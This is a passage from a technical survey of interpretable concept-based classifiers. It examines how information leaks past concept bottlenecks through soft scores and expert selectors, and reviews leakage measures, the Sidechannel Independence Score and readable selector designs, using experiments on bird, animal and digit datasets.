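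The same experiment compares linear and non-linear predictors on identical concepts. When the team left out the labels that annotators had marked as impossible to see, logistic regression was 32.5% accurate, boosted decision trees 36.0% and the network 37.5%. The non-linear models' advantage, which Saralajew and colleagues call marginal, reaches 5 points, more than a single small network gained on any classification task of De Santis and colleagues. When each picture has its own labels, a species no longer has a single description, so the argument that a linear expert can find the closest description no longer guarantees success.

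#### Reading the species from the concept scores

To test whether predictions bypass the concepts, the team trained a CEM and a joint CBM, then fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to their concept scores. If a model predicts more accurately than the probe, the model may be using information that the scores don't contain.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the scores | Probe on rounded scores |
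|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, majority-vote labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, majority-vote labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, labels for each picture | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM, labels for each picture | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The CEM loses 7 to 15 points of accuracy when a classifier receives only its concept scores. A linear probe on its internal embeddings recovers nearly all of the loss (75.0% and 68.6%), so the embeddings contain the missing information and a linear probe is strong enough for the test. The joint CBM loses less, and some of its loss may arise because its predictor was trained jointly with the encoder, while the probe was not.

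With the majority-vote labels, rounding the scores to 0 or 1 hardly changes the probe's accuracy. Lin-M-CBE uses hard concepts, a common defence against leakage, but they don't remove information about the species when the pattern of zeros and ones already identifies it.

Choosing the species whose description is closest to the CEM's rounded concepts is correct 70.5% of the time. The probes reach about 69%, and Lin-M-CBE reaches 68.6% to 70.5% with a different image network. Linear predictors seem to reach about 70% on these labels however they are trained, which suggests that the predicted concepts determine their accuracy.

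#### Changing what the encoder can see

The team next varied the encoder and measured how well a linear probe could identify the species from the encoder's concept scores. Some encoders could use the whole image for every concept. Others computed each score from one small square patch, so a score for the tail couldn't use both the head and the background. All the encoders used majority-vote labels.

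| What each score can draw on | Training | Concepts correct | Species correct (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

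Restricting the encoder to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowers species accuracy by 29 points. Training the same encoder on species as well as concepts recovers 12 of those points because the concept scores become more useful for identifying the bird, but concept accuracy falls by 20 points.

The encoders in the table have a separate set of features for each concept. Making all the concepts share one set lowered both concept and species accuracy in this design. A separate test on a standard CBM examined the magnitude of the feature vector, which can raise many concept scores at once. Fixing the magnitude of both the features and the weights reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but hardly changed concept accuracy.

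Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the extra information about species comes from outside the local patch. They note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the true concepts support. But the 37.5% came from labels for each picture, and an encoder of the same design trained on those labels reached only 25.2%, which makes the comparison less convincing. The patch encoder also gets about 11 concepts per picture wrong instead of 5, which would reduce species accuracy even if no score had depended on irrelevant parts of the picture. The team warns that changing the image network may alter more than the visible area, so the 29 points do not exactly measure one cause.

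#### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

Using patches, the team could check which part of the picture produced each score. They counted a score as well placed if its strongest patch was close to the body part in the concept's name. With majority-vote labels, scores were well placed for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. With labels for each picture, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%.

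Many birds are easiest to identify by the head. If every picture of a species has the same labels, an encoder can use the head to predict the colour of the belly. Small patches don't prevent this, because the encoder can still select a patch that shows the head.

The team also blurred the relevant body part and measured how much the concept's score fell. The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when the team blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone looking only at the concept scores would probably not have found out why.

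This also matters for interventions, because a person who corrects "grey belly" has looked at the belly, but the encoder's value may have depended on the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions, and they studied only the birds with 112 concepts. They accept that some additional information can be harmless when the concept set is incomplete, provided that people know where it comes from.

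Lin-M-CBE wasn't part of the audit. Its encoder is trained without the answer, but its image features cover the whole picture. If its bird concepts also depend on the general look of the species, its 70.5% accuracy overstates what a linear expert could achieve with concepts that describe only visible features, and more faithful concepts could widen the gap to the black box.

### When to expect a loss

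With yes-or-no concepts, a linear expert is at risk when one class has several typical descriptions. Suppose that in species A the males are black with a red bill and the females are brown with a yellow bill, while in species B the males are black with a yellow bill and the females are brown with a red bill. Let p be the difference between the two species' weights for "black", q the difference for "red bill" and r the difference between their constants. To identify all four kinds of bird, a linear expert needs

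p + q + r > 0 and r > 0 for species A

p + r < 0 and q + r < 0 for species B

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives p + q + 2r > 0, and adding the two in the second gives p + q + 2r < 0, so no weights satisfy all four. Two linear experts can satisfy them if the selector sends black birds to one expert and brown birds to the other. This problem doesn't appear in the bird data because majority voting leaves each species with one description.

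Linear experts over numerical concepts can lose accuracy when the relationship between the concepts and the output bends, changes direction or involves a product. The loss is largest when the encoder is precise and the concepts cover a wide range, as with the pendulum. A few experts are often enough if the function bends in only one concept. If the effects of the concepts mostly add up, a single weighted sum can do as well as a network. This may be why a linear layer was about as accurate as a small network on the knee x-rays of Koh and colleagues, where bone spurs and a narrowed joint space both point to a worse grade. On the store sales data of Ismail and colleagues, however, a single linear model did far worse than a neural network.

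If concepts are missing or often wrong, improving them will usually help more than changing the form of the experts. A developer can check this by comparing a linear predictor with a large enough network, both trained on the encoder's output. The comparison should include mixtures as well as single predictors, because on the word problems and the birds, non-linear experts had a much larger advantage when there were several of them. Running both predictors on the true concepts shows how much of the remaining error comes from the encoder.

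## Whether the selector carries information that the concepts lack

In Lin-M-CBE, the experts receive only the concepts, but the selector receives the whole picture and can use anything in it to choose an expert. On the animal data with nine concepts, adding a second linear expert raises accuracy by 23 points, whereas replacing the single expert with a small network over the same concepts raises it by only 0.3 points. Adding a second set of logical rules or a second small network also raises accuracy by about 22 points, so the kind of expert hardly matters. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the selector's choice of expert.

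De Santis and colleagues describe this as compensating for incomplete concepts. They criticise some other models for leaking extra information from the input, and argue that their own model stays transparent because every formula uses only the predicted concepts. But the choice of formula also depends on the picture, so it can pass on something about the answer that no concept expresses. This is leakage if the term covers any information about the answer that reaches the task predictor other than through the concepts. The open questions are how much information can get through this way and whether people can find out what it is.

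### How one choice separates two animals

Suppose that the humpback whale and the blue whale have the same values for all nine concepts. A single function of the concepts then has to give the same answer for both. Two experts with a selector can still separate them, even if each expert has the same concept weights for both whales. This works if the humpback has the larger constant in expert 1, the blue whale has the larger constant in expert 2, and the selector sends each whale to the expert where its own constant is larger. The answer then depends only on the selector's choice, because the concepts add the same amount to both scores.

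The same two experts can separate any number of such pairs, as long as the selector sends one animal of each pair to expert 1 and the other to expert 2. This fits the published results fairly well. Judging by its size, the model with a single linear expert never predicts about 11 of the 50 species. If each of these shares its description with one other species, there are 39 different descriptions, and a perfect single predictor would get 39 of the 50 species right, or 78%, compared with the measured 74%. Adding a third expert doesn't help, which also suggests that most of the ties are pairs, because two experts can't separate three species with identical concepts.

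The selector outputs only one bit, but it has to recognise the animal to compute that bit. The weights don't show why the model answered "humpback" and not "blue whale".

### How much information a choice can carry

De Santis and colleagues reply that a finite set of experts limits how much of the input can bypass the concepts, while weights computed for each input, as in LICEM, have no such limit. A choice among M experts carries at most log₂ M bits, which is 1 bit for two experts and 2.3 bits for five. Naming one of 50 animals takes 5.6 bits, and naming one of 200 birds takes 7.6. Two experts whose outputs did not depend on the concepts could predict only two species between them. A network that generates weights could recognise the animal and produce weights that give that animal the highest score, almost regardless of the concepts.

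The limit is looser than it sounds, though. For any given list of hard concepts, M experts can produce at most M different answers, and none of these is right more often than the best single answer for that list. Averaged over all the lists, this gives

accuracy with M experts ≤ M × best accuracy from the concepts alone

Two experts can therefore double the accuracy that the concepts support. If a bird's visible features supported 37.5% accuracy, the reference point Saralajew and colleagues use, two experts could reach 75%. For the nine animal concepts, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the model. A small M guarantees that the model uses its concepts, but much of its accuracy can still come from elsewhere.

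The limit of log₂ M bits also depends on the model using a single expert for each answer, as Lin-M-CBE does after training. If a model blends its experts according to the selector's probabilities, the exact probabilities carry information too, and the limit no longer holds.

### Noisy pictures and corrected concepts

Intervention tests can show how much a model depends on its selector. Once a person has corrected every concept, any remaining error must come from the experts' formulas or from the choice between them.

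De Santis and colleagues ran one such test with mild noise, replacing 10% of each input with random numbers. On the numerical tasks, the symbolic mixture's error fell almost to zero as they corrected more concepts, so its selector must still have chosen the right formula nearly every time. On the classification tasks, among the models whose formulas people can read in advance, Lin-M-CBE responded best to corrections. They think this is because the true relation between concepts and classes is close to a mixture of linear functions. But a selector that recognises the animal would produce the same result, and 10% noise probably isn't enough to prevent it from recognising the animal.

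In the test with heavy noise, LICEM recovered poorly even when all the concepts were correct. The mixtures with the true formulas or with formulas found by search recovered well, but only the results on the digits and the word problems are evidence about the selector. The pendulum and shape tasks have only one rule, so the team gave their mixtures a single expert, and the selector had nothing to choose.

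Correcting the concepts doesn't correct a wrong choice of expert. For the word problem with the numbers 2, 3 and 1, the four true rules give 4, 8, 5 and −1. If heavy noise made the selector choose at random, the average error would be 3.5 even with perfect concepts and formulas, compared with 2.5 for the best single function. A mixture with a useless selector can therefore be worse than a single function, although its error can't exceed the largest difference between its experts' answers, a limit that has no counterpart for LICEM's weights.

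Nobody has published the heavy-noise test for the nine animal concepts, where the selector matters most. De Santis and colleagues restricted the test to numerical tasks because only those have known true formulas. With corrected concepts and a random selector, the model would get one whale of each pair wrong about half the time. It might also fail on animals with a unique description if the expert that receives them rarely had to recognise them in training. Judging by the published size, the two experts seem to use only about 66 of their 100 weighted sums, so such failures could be common.

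### Leakage through concept scores

The selector is not the only possible route. Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021 how information can leak through the concepts themselves when a model passes on soft values. Suppose the encoder gives "grey" a probability of 0.99 for one species and 0.80 for another. Both mean that the animal is grey. But if the two species' weights for "grey" differ by 20 and their constants by −18, the difference between their scores is

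20 × 0.99 − 18 = 1.8

20 × 0.80 − 18 = −2

and the answer changes. After rounding, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 2 in both cases.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the extra information to training, which requires each concept's score to contain enough information to predict the concept but does not stop it from containing more. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire picture and still meet the requirement.

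They propose a penalty for the excess. A small additional function predicts the score zⱼ from the true concept cⱼ alone, and training maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards correct concepts. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the picture x adds no information about the score beyond what the concept provides.

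For yes-or-no concepts, the target score is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty is half the squared distance from the target. The model also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every score, which hides small differences. If a score varies around its target with a variance of 0.01, it can carry at most ½ log₂ 1.01, or about 0.007 bits, of information beyond whether the concept is present.

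#### Measuring the leak

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known attributes from the concept set and checked whether the scores revealed them anyway. They trained one small network to predict a withheld attribute n from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the concepts and the scores. With H for the uncertainty that remains, the measure is

leakage = [ H(n | c) − H(n | c, z) ] / H(n)

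In the hidden-sign example, the digits reveal nothing about the sign. If the scores revealed it completely, leakage would be 100%.

The table shows the average leakage and the accuracy for four of the five datasets. The first dataset consists of artificial pictures. The task is to recognise an object's shape, and the withheld attribute is the object's horizontal position.

| | Object shapes | CIFAR-10, 64 concepts | Birds, 12 groups of concepts | Animals, 20 concepts |
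|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage: ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Leakage: concept embedding model | 43.2% | 27.2% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Leakage: CBM with strong penalty | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy: ordinary CBM | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy: concept embedding model | 100.0% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy: CBM with strong penalty | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

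The clearest case is the object shapes, where the ordinary CBM is almost perfect but its concepts seem to support only about 25% accuracy. Two other models that use hard concepts reach 24.2%. About three quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy therefore comes from leakage. A small leak is enough to keep accuracy high, since a weak penalty reduces leakage to 10.7% and accuracy is still 92.7%.

The penalty reduces leakage much less on real photographs, and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when pictures vary a lot. The low leakage figures for birds and animals are also hard to interpret, because the measure divides by the attribute's total uncertainty. If the concepts already remove 95% of that uncertainty, leakage can't exceed 5%, even when the scores reveal everything that is left.

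The penalty also affected how the models responded to interventions. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs, while models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most. On the animal data, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded about equally.

Lin-M-CBE's hard concepts already block this route. The penalty applies only to the concept scores, so it wouldn't affect the selector. But the measure would be easy to adapt by replacing the scores z with the index of the chosen expert. Using nine animal concepts leaves 76 withheld attributes for such a test.

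### A score for reliance on the selector

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat all such routes in the same way. They call any additional information z that reaches the task predictor a sidechannel, and describe the models that have one with a single formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. In a concept embedding model, z is the set of embeddings. In the rule-based model CMR, z is the choice of rule, which the paper counts as a sidechannel although every rule is readable. The paper doesn't test Lin-M-CBE, but the formula describes that model exactly if z is the expert's index.

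Their measure compares two ways of running a trained model. The default mode uses the sidechannel normally. The bottleneck mode replaces p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, such as the average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer:

SIS = (1 / N) Σᵢ 1[ default answer for xᵢ = bottleneck answer for xᵢ ]

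For Lin-M-CBE, the bottleneck mode would choose experts in their usual proportions without using the picture. A score of 100% would mean that the selector never affects the answer. The measurement needs a fairly large test set. With 1,000 pictures and a score of 60%, the inequality that Debot and Marra use gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%, although they report 58% to 62%.

The score can also become part of training. The model then maximises

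log p(y | c, x) + α log p(c | x) − β × difference between the two modes' predictions

so that it has to pay for using the sidechannel.

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on 200,000 celebrity photographs and on pairs of handwritten digits that the models had to add. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their sidechannels, even when the concepts were sufficient and the task predictor was powerful enough to do without the sidechannel. Models trained with the penalty relied on their sidechannels much less and responded better to corrections. In a linear model that judged whether a face was young, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed sidechannel values without the penalty. The penalty moved the weight to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

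On the digit sums, the models with readable task predictors had to give up either accuracy or independence from the sidechannel. Debot and Marra explain this by what a linear function can't express. Their models treat each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question, and no weighted sum can say yes to 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 but no to 0 + 0 and 9 + 9. This difficulty depends on the form of the output, however. A model that picks the highest score can add two digits with one linear expert by giving each possible sum s the score

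2s(a + b) − s²

which is highest when s = a + b. Since Lin-M-CBE picks among classes in this way, it might need its selector less than these results suggest.

CMR also failed on the digit sums at first, but a version with rules from a decision tree was nearly perfect on both measures. Another weakness is that the selector in Debot and Marra's implementation of CMR chooses a rule for each class separately. With two rules and 50 classes, these choices could carry up to 50 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single choice between two experts.

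### A difference in rules or a missing concept

A selector that chooses between rules doesn't always add information that the concepts lack. In the product example, the choice depends only on the first digit, which is already a concept, but in the hidden-sign example it depends on the sign, which is not one of the concepts.

SIS can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how much the model uses the selector, not what information the selector carries. The table shows the results of three tests on these examples, each of which has two experts. For SIS, the bottleneck mode draws one of the experts at random.

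| Test | Hidden sign | Product |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 55% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the expert once the digits are known | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average error when the selector sees the picture | 0 | 3 |
| Average error when the selector sees only the digits | 4.5 | 3 |

Debot and Marra would defend the stricter measure. They argue that a choice can be opaque even when the concepts contain all the information behind it. Suppose five concepts are all true and a model selects the rule "yes if all five are true". The rule "always yes" would have given the same answer, and a person can't tell why the model selected one over the other. This is a fair objection to an unreadable selector, but opacity is a different problem from missing information.

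The most direct test for a missing concept is to retrain the selector on the concepts alone. If accuracy stays the same, the concepts already determined which rule to use. If it drops to the level of a single predictor, the selector was using information the concepts lack. For the nine animal concepts, accuracy would almost certainly drop to about 74%, because linear experts with a concept-only selector are still a function of the concepts, and four kinds of single predictor all stop at about that level. For the birds with 112 concepts, the published figures don't settle the question, since a single network over the concepts gains as much as the additional linear experts do.

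A second test would help identify what information the concepts lack by training a small decision tree to predict the selector's choice from attributes that the model doesn't use. If the choice closely follows one of these attributes, such as whether the animal lives in the sea, a developer can add it as a concept.

But the grouping may not correspond to any concept. When the selector only has to separate the two animals in each of 11 pairs, it can do so in 1,024 equally good ways, ignoring how the experts are numbered. Separate training runs would probably produce different groupings, whereas runs on the hidden-sign example should all separate plus from minus. Comparing groupings across runs would therefore help distinguish a missing concept from an arbitrary split. De Santis and colleagues trained every model five times, so they could make this comparison without further training.

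### Selectors that people can read

The simplest readable selector is Jordan and Jacobs's linear selector, applied to concepts instead of raw features. With two experts and 112 bird concepts, it has only 113 parameters, compared with 44,800 weights in the experts. This selector also uses the corrected concept values, so correcting the misread 7 in 7 × 9 would now give the right answer.

Such a selector can't supply information that the concepts lack. In principle, it never has to lose more accuracy than the mixture gained over one linear expert, because it can always choose the same expert. This is at most 1.9 points for the birds with 112 concepts, 4.2 for CIFAR-10 and 23.1 for the animals with nine concepts. On the last two tasks, the selector would probably lose nearly all of that, because a single network over the concepts barely improves on a linear expert. A linear selector could keep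 more accuracy by reading the features of a pretrained image network, but people couldn't interpret its weights because those features have no names.

#### Regions around chosen points

*Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand, 2026) chooses experts by distance. Each expert has a point of interest and a radius, and handles every input within that radius. One more expert handles the inputs outside all of these regions. Users can supply the points, such as the typical clients of an insurance company, or let the algorithm learn them. Users can then easily understand why the model chose an expert, for example because the client resembles a particular typical client.

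The regions can overlap. If Kᵢ is 1 when an input lies in region i and 0 otherwise, the loss for that input is

Σᵢ Kᵢ × loss of expert i + Πᵢ (1 − Kᵢ) × loss of the outside expert

When several experts cover the same input, the loss is zero only if all of them are right, which discourages contradictions. If experts still disagree about a new input, the method doesn't pick one, because Diaby and colleagues think it is better to report the ambiguity and let the user decide.

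They also prove a limit on the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error on new data. With m training examples, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

(1 / λ) [ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2 / δ) ] + λσ² / 2m

P is a distribution over possible models, fixed before training, and Q is the distribution after training. λ is a setting of the algorithm, and σ measures how much the loss can vary. Q includes the points and the radii, so the guarantee covers the choice of expert as well as the experts. The algorithm minimises the training error plus KL(Q ‖ P) / λ, which favours a Q close to P.

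Diaby and colleagues report that the method competes with existing methods and some opaque models on real data. They work with features, but the idea would carry over to yes-or-no concepts, where the distance could be the number of concepts that differ. One expert might then handle every bird that differs from a typical crow in at most ten concepts. The encoder's mistakes would put some birds near a border in the wrong region, since Lin-M-CBE gets about five bird concepts wrong per picture. Like a linear selector over concepts, regions defined by concepts can't separate two whales with the same description, so they would also lose most of the 23 points on the nine animal concepts.

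#### Groups of features with names

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, make the options readable and leave the selector opaque. People, or GPT-4, first sort the features into named groups. For online courses, these include effort, regularity and proactivity. Each expert fᵢ receives only the features in its own group, and the model computes

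Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ fᵢ(features in group i)

A neural network computes the weights G(x)ᵢ from all the features, and a threshold sets most of the weights to zero. A teacher might then learn that the model used only a student's regularity and video watching to predict whether the student would pass. The experts can be neural networks too, so the teacher doesn't learn how the model used those features.

The model loses little accuracy, if any, compared with an ordinary network. On eight datasets covering education, health, text and artificial data, it was more accurate on seven and 2.8 points less accurate on the eighth. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because they use the best grouping for each dataset.

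In a user study, 56 teachers compared explanations from several interpretable models for use in helping struggling students. They found the explanations from Swamy and colleagues' model more useful, concise and trustworthy, and easier to act on. This is evidence that people like short explanations in familiar terms. It doesn't show that the teachers could tell when a prediction was wrong. In the apartment study, people could like a readable model without using it any better.

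Swamy and colleagues say that such an explanation lets a teacher know that the model used no other aspects of the student's behaviour. This is true of the experts but not of the whole model, because the selector takes every group as input. If the selector activates "regularity" only for students whose effort is low, its choice reveals something about effort, even though effort doesn't appear in the explanation. With ten groups, the pattern of active and inactive groups alone can carry almost 10 bits, and the weights can carry more. One could check for this by replacing the values of the inactive groups with another student's. If the prediction changes, the model was using them.
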